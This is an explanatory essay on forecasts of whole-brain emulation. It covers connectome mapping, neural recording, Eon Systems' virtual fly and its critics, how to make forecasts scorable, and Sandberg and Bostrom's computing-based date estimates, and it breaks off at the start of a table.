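# Forecasts of brain reverse-engineering and whole-brain emulation, and who is qualified to judge them

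## What it would mean to reverse-engineer or emulate a brain

Whole-brain emulation means building a computer model of an entire brain that reproduces the brain's internal causal dynamics, and so its behaviour, at some chosen level of detail. Reverse-engineering the brain means working out its principles of operation well enough to build something that works the same way, without copying any one brain. Nobody has yet done either for a whole nervous system, not even that of *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. Futurists, engineers and neuroscientists have been predicting dates for both since the 1980s.

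Brains signal mainly through neurons, cells with long branching extensions. Neurons usually communicate where a branch of one meets another, at a junction called a synapse. The sending cell releases chemicals across a tiny gap, and these make the receiving cell more or less likely to become active. Most neurons in vertebrates send their signals as spikes, electrical pulses of about a millisecond, which a cell fires when its combined inputs push its voltage past a threshold. In the roundworm, only a few neurons seem to spike. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use, and neuroscientists think this is a large part of how animals learn. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. It shows which cells can signal to which, but not what signals actually pass between them.

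### Understanding, simulating and emulating

Forecasts often fail to distinguish between understanding how brains work, simulating brain-like activity and emulating a particular brain. A project could succeed at one without making progress on the others.

*Visuomotor decision-making through multifeature convergence in the larval zebrafish hindbrain* (2026) gives a small example of understanding how a brain works. The researchers proposed a fairly simple model, built of a few kinds of computing unit, based only on how the fish respond to what they see. They then imaged the brain and found neurons that may carry out the proposed computations, some responding to motion, some to brightness and some combining the two. If they are right, an engineer could build the same decision rule into a robot. But the rule does not specify how the hundred thousand or so neurons of a given fish connect, so nobody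 could rebuild that fish from it.

Simulation here means matching a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the workings behind them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) illustrates how this differs from emulation with the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it would most likely invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

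Adding simulated neurons does not close that gap by itself. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* recounts that they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. They simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of natural speed. The simulation was a feat of computing, but it is very little evidence of when anyone will copy a human brain, because the connections that make one brain differ from another were guesses.

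Even specialists use the terms inconsistently. Schons, who led the survey, told the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators. In his own essay, he says they are not, because their architecture differs from the brain's.

No one has yet completed a brain emulation, but a fruit-fly model from 2024 suggests that it could be done without much understanding of how the brain works. Shiu and colleagues, then at Berkeley, connected more than 127,000 digital neurons according to the fly's connectome, fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. The resulting patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model produced the signals that make a fly stick out its tongue. The wiring supplied much of what the researchers would otherwise have needed from a theory of feeding. The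 same approach, carried much further, could conceivably produce a working copy that its builders could not explain, much as someone can copy a program without being able to read its code.

Sebastian Seung of Princeton, a leader of the mapping project, told The New York Times (2024) that "mind uploading — for a fly, at least — is becoming mainstream science". That conflates the different aims. Most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, as Schons points out, and the model did not fly, socialise, learn or sing. Uploading in the usual sense would also preserve what the individual had learned, which a feeding reflex common to all flies does not demonstrate.

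Each aim helps with the other. Anyone building an emulation has to know which biological details matter and which can be left out (see the section on the critical scale below), and knowing that is part of understanding the brain. Schons argues that a working emulation would in turn be the best tool yet for finding out how brains work, since researchers could alter any part of it at will. He may well be right, but researchers would still have to work out an explanation from those experiments.

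### Mapping, recording and modelling

An emulation needs data on the brain's structure, data on its activity, and a computational model that puts the two together.

To map structure, researchers fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces every neuron from one section to the next. People then correct the tracing errors, which is called proofreading. The finished map shows the network's architecture, but electron microscope images reveal little about which transmitter a synapse uses or which receptors and ion channels a cell carries. These properties govern how strong a connection is and how readily a neuron fires.

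Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate individual neurons in the worm's head while imaging the rest, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often differed from predictions based on the anatomy, because worm neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. A connectome narrows down the possible models of a nervous system, but in the worm, at least, it is not enough to identify the right one.

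Neural recording, the measurement of living neurons over time, supplies part of what is missing. Electrodes detect single spikes to the millisecond, but only from hundreds to a few thousand cells at once. Calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow under a microscope, reaches far more cells, but typically at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to separate spikes in many kinds of neuron. Modellers use some recordings to set the adjustable numbers in their equations and hold others back to check whether the model behaves like the animal. Recordings alone often cannot determine those numbers, because many different models can produce the same activity. Experiments that switch neurons on or off, as Randi's team did, rule out some of these models.

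To build the model, researchers give each neuron an equation, simple or elaborate, connect the equations according to the map, and fit them to the recordings. Ideally the model then drives a virtual body whose movements feed back into the model's sensory input. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, does this for 136 of the worm's neurons and reproduces its zigzag crawl. The team could check only five of the neuron models against electrical recordings from real cells, and had to set the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions.

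Critics of emulation often ask why there is still no convincing digital worm, decades after the worm's wiring diagram was published. Schons answers that the necessary activity data never existed. A crawling worm twists and swings its head so fast that tracking software loses the cells, and the best recordings capture about half the neurons in worms held still and under a third in worms that move freely. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes the worm as proof that emulation cannot work. It is less reassuring for forecasters, because it means that a small nervous system is not necessarily easy to emulate.

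Mapping a brain's wiring destroys the brain, so anyone who wants both wiring and activity from one animal must record the activity first. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) describes the largest attempt so far in a mammal. The team imaged the activity of neurons in about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain while the animal looked at visual stimuli, then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. In 1979 Francis Crick had used almost exactly this goal, the wiring of a cubic millimetre and the firing of all its neurons, as his example of something it was no use asking for. It has still not been fully met, since the team recorded only excitatory neurons, and proofreaders have so far corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of the cells.

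### How far the work has got in five animals

Researchers usually treat five organisms as steps towards the human brain. In the table, "whole-brain recording" means recording at least 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time, the threshold used in the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. The report's web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, uses 95%, which changes none of the answers in the table. The next section gives the formal tests for an emulation.

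| Organism | Neurons | Full connectome, late 2026? | Whole-brain recording, late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | Yes; first in 1986, about ten datasets since | No; about half the neurons, for minutes at a time |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Not finished; whole brains imaged, proofreading under way | No, but the closest; about 80% with slow calcium imaging |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain, 160,000 or more with the nerve cord | Yes, for both sexes | No; a small share |
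| Mouse | about 70 million | No; about 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | No; up to about a million neurons, 1–2% |
| Human | about 86 billion | No; about 1 mm³ of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | No; tiny samples from patients |

The fruit fly is the largest animal on this list with a full connectome, and its row has changed fastest. FlyWire, the consortium that Seung helped to lead, published a female brain with 139,255 proofread neurons in October 2024. A map joining an adult fly's brain to its nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord, followed in *Nature* on 8 June 2026, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. The journal version of a male brain and nerve cord with more than 166,000 neurons appeared in September 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. *Sexual dimorphism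 in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) had already presented the male map as a preprint in October 2025, so a forecaster could date the milestone to 2025 or 2026.

The coverage figures in the recording column can depend on whether they measure brain volume or count neurons. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, measured voltage directly in young fish held still, scanning the brain about 200 times a second. Their microscope covered about 85% of the brain's volume. After discarding regions spoiled by blood flow, they kept usable traces from at most 19,039 cells, about a quarter of the 78,000 neurons they assume a fish of that age has.

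The share of neurons recorded also depends on the estimate of the brain's total. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, mentions a calcium recording of more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons. That is about 70% of the usual rounded total of 100,000, but close to 90% of 78,000. For flies he puts the recorded share at 1%, whereas the survey he led describes recordings from tens of thousands of neurons, which would be a much larger share. These figures don't clearly change any "no" in the table to a "yes", but the zebrafish entry is closer to the threshold than the table suggests.

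Mapping the connectomes of larger brains seems to be mainly a problem of scale, because preserved tissue can be imaged over many years. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025) think a mouse connectome could soon be feasible and a human one rather later (costs are covered two sections below). Recording brain activity is harder because the animal has to stay alive and light does not travel far through brain tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording at single-neuron resolution to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its activity in worms, fish and flies, then applying those rules to mammals. Forecasters who give a date for human emulation are therefore usually assuming, whether or not they say so,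 that such rules exist and carry over from one species to another.

People want to know the date for different reasons. A working emulation would let medical researchers test drugs and study diseases such as Alzheimer's on a computer before using scarce living tissue, so the date affects what to fund now. People who plan to have their brains preserved after death, in the hope of being revived or copied later, want to know how long the storage has to last. AI forecasters see emulation as another route to human-level machine intelligence, perhaps one that starts closer to human values, and they need to know whether it could arrive early enough to matter.

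## Stating a forecast so that it can be scored

In October 2009, the economist Arnold Kling complained on Econlib about engineers who say that "someday we can reverse-engineer the human brain". He argued that nobody can falsify this claim, because a thousand years could pass without success and somebody could still be making it. He was arguing with Robin Hanson, another economist, over whether he should defer to technologists (see the section on who may judge). Kling ended by saying that if engineers set milestones and bet money on when they would reach them, he would probably bet against them.

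Kling is right that no amount of failure could disprove a claim that something will happen "someday", though success would prove it. A claim that it will "never" happen has the opposite problem, since one success would refute it but nothing could confirm it. Kling did not mention that sceptics can also avoid being proved wrong. A commenter on Econlib predicted that when a machine does learn, some people will deny that it is really learning and fall back on a concept of the brain too vague to test. The same commenter asked whether Kling thought artificial intelligence was impossible or only that experts underestimate how long it will take. Kling's stated view, that it will be "very difficult", is consistent with either position.

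To bet, both sides would have to agree on what counts as success, the deadline and who decides, and the odds they accepted would show how confident they were. Kling offered to bet but named no milestone, date or odds, so he was inviting a forecast rather than making one. Another commenter pointed him to a 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The two sides could have based a bet on it, but they would still have had to write the terms.

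### What a forecaster has to settle

Anyone who wants others to be able to score a forecast of brain emulation has to fix six things:

- The organism. Success with a worm may be weak evidence about a human. Even "a fly" is ambiguous, since it can mean the brain alone or the brain and nerve cord.
- The level of detail. A modeller can treat a neuron as a single point that fires or as a branching structure with many parts, and can let its connections change with experience or hold them fixed.
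- The test. This means what the model has to do, how closely it has to match the animal, in what situations and for how long.
- The judge, preferably someone with no stake in the answer.
- The date, along with the event that has to happen by then. A bet on the male fly's connectome, for instance, could have turned on whether a preprint counts.
- The probability.

Once the outcome is known, the forecast can be scored. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 33% chance scores 0.11 if it fails to happen and 0.45 if it happens. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, and someone who is certain and wrong scores 1. A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because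 events with a 33% chance happen a third of the time. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen, can only be measured over many forecasts. This is a good reason to ask for milestones, since a forecaster's only prediction can't be checked until 2060 if that is the year it covers.

Careful researchers also publish forecasts that nobody could score. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, concludes that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons "could arrive within the decade". The decade might end in 2030 or 2035, and "could" might mean a 10% chance or an 80% chance. The wording is reasonable for a summary written partly for funders, but it doesn't give a date that a reader could quote.

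Small changes in wording can also turn one forecast into another. In August 2010, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of artificial intelligence. The press reported that he predicted researchers would reverse-engineer the brain in about a decade. Kurzweil says he predicted only that researchers would understand the brain's "basic principles of operation" within two decades.

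The press version was due in 2020 and failed. Kurzweil's own version is not due until 2030, and it will be hard to score even then, because he did not specify which principles are basic or who decides when somebody has understood them. Neuroscientists already understand some circuits well. Flies, for instance, have a ring of neurons that works as an internal compass: as the fly turns, the activity moves round the ring. In 2030 a supporter could list a few dozen such findings and a critic could list everything still unexplained, and both lists would be accurate. (A later section scores Kurzweil's forecasts as a group.)

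### Three tests for an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by how the model is built. On their website, they require it to cover approximately all of an animal's neurons, follow an accurate map of its synapses, include a diversity of cell types, represent each neuron as at least a point, and run at the timescale of spikes. The website's threshold for a whole brain is 95% of both its neurons and its volume, while the full text's is 90% of its neurons only.

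A model could meet all these criteria and still behave nothing like the animal. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are necessary but not sufficient, and they treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, measured by how well the model's predictions match biology. The list also omits learning and neuromodulation (chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond). An emulation whose connections never changed would pass, even though it could never form a lasting memory. That may be acceptable for studying reflexes, but not to someone hoping to be revived as a copy.

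Schons requires more of what he calls a biologically faithful emulation. It must also have neurons modelled in several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, cells other than neurons, interacting systems of neuromodulators and a virtual body. In October 2025 he judged that no existing model was fully accurate. His requirements are still mostly about how a model is built, and they would exclude a simpler model that behaved perfectly. Whether such a model is possible depends on how much biological detail matters, which a later section discusses.

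A 2024 survey of neuroscientists (see the section on surveys) instead required the emulation's behaviour to be "indistinguishable" from the original's. This seems closer to what most people want from an emulation, but on its own it would also admit a simulation that produced the right behaviour by an entirely different mechanism. The criterion also needs to specify who is trying to tell the difference and for how long. A virtual worm might fool an observer for five minutes on a bare dish but fail as soon as the observer added an unfamiliar smell. Zanichelli and colleagues offer scales that would help to specify the test. One covers learning over periods from seconds to years, and another ranges from familiar situations, like those used to fit the model, to entirely new ones.

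Using a numerical score instead of an observer's judgment still leaves it difficult to tell whether a brain has been emulated. Schons describes ZAPBench, a benchmark in which modellers predict the future activity of more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons from their past activity. Anyone can check the result, but the first entries included time-series models and models that predict the next frames of a video, and neither kind needs a wiring diagram. A good score would show that someone can forecast a fish's brain activity, which is useful, but it wouldn't show that they had emulated the brain.

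Metaculus, a website that collects and combines probability forecasts, lets experts decide the outcome of its question *Before 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* (2020). The worm must be uploaded "to the satisfaction of top computational neuroscientists". The title alone doesn't specify which neuroscientists count as "top", how many of them must be satisfied, or what criteria they should use. One panel might accept an uploaded worm that crawls convincingly, while a stricter panel might reject it because it cannot learn. The advantage of using experts is that they can reject a trick that nobody foresaw when the question opened.

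In mid-October 2025 the combined forecast, displayed beside Metaculus' *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped* (2021), was 33% from 115 forecasters. It had been 30% that February, when the question was titled Metaculus' *By 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* (2020). The word "by" could have misled a reader into counting 2030 itself. The October figure predates the fly announcement discussed below, so it was not a reaction to it.

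Two other questions about the worm show how much the test matters. One is when a digital model will reproduce the worm's full range of behaviour with at least 90% accuracy. In early October 2025, the median answer on Metaculus was 2059, with a range starting at 2044. Two weeks later the median was 2063. Only ten people had answered, too few to make either year reliable. Still, a range starting at 2044 is much later than a one-in-three chance before 2030 would suggest. The difference may come from different people answering, but it looks as though forecasters expect top neuroscientists to accept a model that reproduces much less than the worm's full behaviour.

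The other question, Metaculus' *Assuming the neuronal input-output FRO is funded by 2025* (2023), has a more precise test. It is about whether, before 2031, a model will be able to predict what every neuron in the worm does when an experimenter stimulates one of them. Sixteen forecasters gave it 25%. Researchers have already measured many such responses in real worms, so a judge would have data to compare with the predictions, but the question's author would still need to set the allowable error. The 25% also applies only if a particular research organisation gets its funding, so quoting the figure without that condition changes the forecast.

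### Eon's fruit fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, quoted in Futurism, wrote that sensory input flowed in, activity spread through the complete connectome and motor commands flowed out, closing this loop "for the first time in a whole-brain emulation".

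The brain in the video is mostly the model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Inputs raise or lower its voltage, which drains back towards rest, and the neuron fires and resets if the voltage reaches a threshold. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that the team had to choose only a few numbers and took the rest from the connectome. Every neuron has the same resting voltage, threshold, time constant and delay. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is *k* × *n*, where *n* is the number of synapses between them, counted as negative if they inhibit, and *k* is a single constant for the whole brain, which the researchers found by trial and error.

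Eon Systems' contribution was to connect this brain model to a body. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) lists the parts, all published earlier by Shiu's group or others. The body is NeuroMechFly, an 87-joint model based on an X-ray scan of a fly and run in a physics simulator. When a virtual leg touches sugar, the program activates the brain's sugar-sensing neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time, and the program reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two control steering, another sets forward speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its new position changes the sensory input, and the cycle repeats.

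The simulated brain influences when and in which direction the fly walks, but separate software, already trained to imitate the walking of real flies, moves the legs. Eon compares this to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair but limited, because a real fly has more than a thousand of these command neurons, which work in groups, and Eon uses only a handful. Eon also acknowledges that the simulated fly's vision is somewhat "decorative", because it has little effect on the fly's behavior. In the video, the fly finds the food by taste cues.

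Reports of the simulated fly often gave an accuracy figure, usually 95%. According to ForkLog, the model predicts the fly's motor behaviour with about 95% accuracy. Startbase attributes the figure to the 2024 brain model, which had no body. Startbase is probably right, because the sentence ForkLog quotes in support is about which neurons respond to taste. If so, 95% is how often that model's predictions about particular circuits were correct, not how much of a real fly's behaviour the virtual fly reproduces or how often it behaves correctly.

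torre.news' *Scientists complete first-ever ‘virtual brain upload’* has a different figure. It reports that Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, claimed 91% "behavioral accuracy" with no hand-tuning. This is difficult to reconcile with the company's own technical account, which gives no accuracy figure and describes the links between brain and body as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand". A percentage is of little use to a forecaster without a list of the things predicted and a rule for what counted as correct.

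Critics focused on whether the fly's wiring contributed to the result. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment that Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team published about two weeks after Eon's announcement. They connected a simulated worm nervous system to a virtual fly body and used deep reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, to teach the combination to walk. It learned to do so even though worms have no legs. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said researchers should run the same kind of check with a randomly connected network. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus thought that any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might produce a walking fly, and that nobody could tell whether Eon's model was any better until the company published the details.

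The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning too, but Eon describes hand-chosen links and walking software trained by imitation. If Eon's description is correct, Brunton's hybrid is not an exact parallel, because nobody optimised the connection between Eon's brain and its body. Turaga's objection still holds. Software already trained to walk will probably do so on almost any steering signal, so the walking is little evidence about the brain. The grooming is better evidence, because the dust signal had to travel through the simulated wiring to reach the neurons that trigger grooming. But the 2024 model had already shown this without a body. The obvious next experiment is to shuffle the connections and see whether the simulated fly still cleans itself when dusty and eats when it tastes sugar.

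Philip Shiu, who built the 2024 model and is now Eon's head of engineering, largely accepted the criticism. He told The Transmitter it was fair to say that this was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon's technical post was also much more careful than the company's announcement, and warns readers not to take the simulated fly as proof that structure alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour.

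The table applies the three tests. The Metaculus question is about worms, so the last row borrows only its standard.

| Requirement | Does Eon's fly meet it? |
|---|---|
| Approximately all neurons | Yes at 90%; at 95% it depends on the count |
| Accurate map of synapses | Yes |
| Diversity of cell types | Doubtful; neurons excite or inhibit, but otherwise share the same electrical properties |
| At least point neurons | Yes |
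| Timescale of spikes | Yes in the brain; brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds |
| Behaviour indistinguishable from a fly's | No; a few behaviours, with no learning, hunger or other internal state to speak of |
| Leading computational neuroscientists satisfied | No, judging by those who commented publicly |

Eon says the model has approximately 140,000 neurons, while The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* puts the number at over 125,000. The 2024 model had just over 127,000, about 91% of the 139,255 in the published connectome, so it would pass the 90% threshold but fail the 95% one.

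Eon's fly comes close to being a minimal emulation, and an indulgent judge might call it one. But the 2024 model already had every feature that counts in the fly's favor, and the minimal criteria do not require a body. Anyone who calls Eon's fly an emulation on those grounds should date the achievement to 2024 and credit the earlier team. Shiu helped write the criteria, and Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that he holds equity in Eon. They published the criteria months before the video, so there is no reason to think that anyone tailored them to it, but someone other than Shiu should judge a bet on Eon's next claim.

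### Flies that play video games

The complete map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord set off a second wave of claims in September 2026. Google publicised the map on a Thursday. By the following Monday, software engineers were showing the connectome being trained to play the video games *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Others had it playing the rhythm game *Beat Saber*.

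The claim that a fly connectome can play *Doom* can be scored, and has arguably come true, but it is not a claim about emulation. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the *Beat Saber* fly said that it was overtrained on one track and could not play others, so it hardly uses what it sees. Mineault calls the connectome "beside the point" in these projects, because either flexible software on top of it learns the game, or training adjusts its connections so that they no longer have a fly's synaptic strengths.

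These models begin from a more complete map than Eon's did. Their map includes the nerve cord, through which a simulated brain could eventually control a body more naturally. They start well on the construction criteria, but any project that retrains the connections weakens its claim to follow an accurate connectome. They fail completely on behaviour, because flies don't play *Doom* and so there is no animal to compare them with. A sceptic could test any of them quickly by giving it a new track or level and then repeating the training with a shuffled connectome. If the shuffled version learned just as well, the fly's wiring would have contributed nothing.

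### Eon's mouse forecast as a scorable claim

Eon has also said what it wants to do next, and the accounts differ. According to The Decoder, the company plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. Gizmodo's *Could This AI Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading* reports a prediction that it can simulate a mouse's entire connectome in that time. The journalist Robert Hart writes that Eon "wants to build" a full digital emulation. A plan, a prediction and a wish deserve different probabilities, and simulating a connectome is easier than emulating a mouse. A version that someone could score might read:

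> By 31 March 2028, Eon Systems will publish the code and data for a model of one adult mouse's brain. The model will include at least 95% of the brain's neurons across 95% of its volume. It will take its connections from a synapse-level map of that brain, include diverse cell types, and represent each neuron as at least a point neuron simulated at the timescale of spikes. It will control a virtual mouse body. Three computational neuroscientists with no financial tie to Eon, chosen before the end of 2026, will compare its predictions with recordings and behaviour that Eon did not use to build it. At least two will find that it predicts both better than the same model with its connections shuffled. Eon is to supply the probability.

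For a brain of 70 million neurons, 95% means at least 66.5 million. Eon might reasonably object to some of these terms, and it would be useful to know which. The behavioural test is deliberately easy, since an emulation could beat a shuffled brain and still behave very differently from a mouse. The hard part is mapping the brain, which takes up more than 400 cubic millimetres in a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current mapping efforts are aiming for ten. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts the cost of a mouse emulation project at a billion dollars or more. In October 2025 the 27 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 58% chance that anyone would publish an exascale connectome, roughly the amount of data in a whole mouse brain, by June 2031. Eon's deadline is more than three years earlier, and it would be hard to defend giving Eon more than a few per cent chance of meeting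 it.

Without the map and the test, the forecast becomes almost trivial to fulfill. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating the mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory, and the Fudan team has already run a model more than a thousand times larger with guessed connections. Eon could probably run 70 million simulated neurons this year, give them a virtual mouse body and announce a mouse brain. Articles could then disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

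Readers can start checking the strict version before 2028. To publish a working model by then, a team must first image the whole brain and still have time for tracing, proofreading and modelling. A sensible milestone would be to have imaged a whole mouse brain, finely enough to show its synapses, by the end of March 2027. If Eon has no such images by then, a full year before the deadline, anyone who bet against it can expect to win.

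## Building a date from scanning, recording and computing

Once forecasters have settled what would count as an emulation, they usually split the work into parts, estimate when each part will be ready, and take the latest of those dates, because an emulation can't run until every part is in place. A critic can attack one estimate without rejecting the rest, and the forecaster can replace a figure when a better one appears. The method has a bias, because some parts have decades of price data and others have almost none, which tempts forecasters to base the date on the parts that are easy to measure.

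### A year for each level of detail

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, invited specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing to a two-day workshop on copying a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussion into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. They divided the work into scanning a brain, converting the scan into a software model, and running the model. They calculated dates only for the computing, for which they had long price records.

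The size of the computer depends on how much biology the model includes, so Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail. Level 1 represents a mind as a few hundred information-processing modules, and level 11 tracks quantum interactions between molecules. Level 4 follows each neuron's firing and the changing state of its synapses. Level 5 divides the neurons into small compartments and adds ion channels, currents and voltages. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals in each compartment. In an informal poll at the workshop, most people thought an emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6 (the next section discusses whether they were right).

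These are the roadmap's requirements for running a human brain in real time, with the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing:

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Year for memory | Operations per second | Year for processing, fast trend | Year for processing, slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking network | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections | 8,000 | 2019 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
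| 5, electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments, 10 variables each | 10,000 | 2019 | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6, metabolome | 10¹⁶ compartments, 100 chemicals each | 1,000,000 | 2029 | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

A hardware trend turns a requirement into a year by a short formula:

year = *Y* + *T* × log₁₀(*C* / *C*₀)

Here *C* is the computing power the model needs, *C*₀ is what the budget buys in year *Y*, and *T* is the number of years in which computing per dollar improves tenfold. For memory, Sandberg and Bostrom put *T* at 4.8 years. For processing, they used 3.7 years, based on the price and performance of supercomputers, and 6.4 years, based on commodity computers. Going from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the processing needed by 10,000, or four tenfold steps, which delays the date by about 26 years on the slow trend. Spending $1 billion instead of $1 million gains three tenfold steps, which makes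 the processing date 11 years earlier on the fast trend or 19 years earlier on the slow one. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human, so its processing date is earlier by the same amounts.

Because the formula uses a logarithm, a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by only about five years. Sandberg and Bostrom used this to defend their rough counts, and their table contains such an error. At level 4 they allow 10 operations for each of 10¹⁵ connections, a thousand times a second, which comes to 10¹⁹ operations a second instead of the 10¹⁸ they print. Correcting this would delay the level 4 dates by about four to six years. They also left out the virtual body and surroundings, which they expected to need a few hundred trillion operations a second, less than a thousandth of the level 4 total. The choice of level or trend matters much more than either of these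 corrections.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is detailed enough. The fast trend easily supports this conclusion, but the slow trend supports it only with a billion-dollar budget, which gives a date of 2049.

The fast trend has already proved wrong for level 4, since nobody could run a human-sized spiking network in real time for $1 million in 2019. Schons estimates that simulating the human brain with the simplest possible neurons would now need about 20,000 graphics processors, which cost far more than $1 million. The slow trend has been more accurate. It gives 2023 for a budget of $1 billion, or 2029 after restoring the missing factor of ten, and that budget could now buy a machine of roughly the right size.

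The computing requirements are still uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ operations a second and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory, which is more processing and less memory than the roadmap's level 4. For the mouse, their website gives 5 to 10 quadrillion operations a second, while their full text gives about 0.1 quadrillion. On the roadmap's trends, that difference alone shifts the projected date by six to thirteen years.

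### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

The roadmap gives a different year for every combination of level, budget and trend, without indicating how likely each one is. It also has no dates for scanning or neuroscience. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to deal with both problems. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of results then serves as the forecast. Sandberg ran his model 100,000 times, and each run went through these steps:

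1. Draw a level of detail from a bell curve centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a standard deviation of one level. Look up the processing it needs, using the roadmap's estimates.
2. Draw a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a random sample from historical data on computing power per dollar and fit an S-shaped curve to it, so that progress eventually levels off. The hardware date is the year when the curve, multiplied by the budget, reaches the requirement. In some runs it never does.
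4. Draw a year within the next 30 for the start of serious, industrial-scale research on scanning. Then draw the time until it succeeds, from a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation of 10 years. If the draw is negative, drop the minus sign.
5. From the same starting year, draw the time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. This distribution is much wider, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
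6. Take the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates.

Suppose one run draws level 5 and a budget of $100 million, and its hardware curve matches the roadmap's slow trend. The computer is then ready in 2055. If research starts in 2025, scanning takes 12 years and the neuroscience takes 28, scanning is ready in 2037 and the neuroscience in 2053, so the emulation arrives in 2055, when the computer is ready. If the run had drawn level 4 instead, the computer would have been ready in 2029, but the emulation would have arrived only two years sooner, in 2053, because the neuroscience would not have been finished until then.

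If three independent parts each have an even chance of being ready by 2050, there is only a one in eight chance that all three will be. Forecasters working by hand can easily miss this, and if they estimate a median date for each part and report the latest, they will tend to name too early a year. In Sandberg's model, scanning and neuroscience start together, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

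Among the runs in which emulation arrived, it came by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three quarters. It came before 2040 in only 2.4%. These figures exclude the 20% of all runs in which hardware never became good enough. With those runs included, the chance of emulation by 2064 was 40%, and it reached 50% only in the early 2070s. Sandberg warns against taking the 20% seriously as a probability of failure. The model also assumes that the scientific problem has a solution, so it leaves out the possibility that emulation cannot work at all.

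Sandberg reran the model with different hardware assumptions and kept the rest the same:

| Hardware assumption | Median year, if it arrives | Middle half of results | Runs that never arrive | Last part to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
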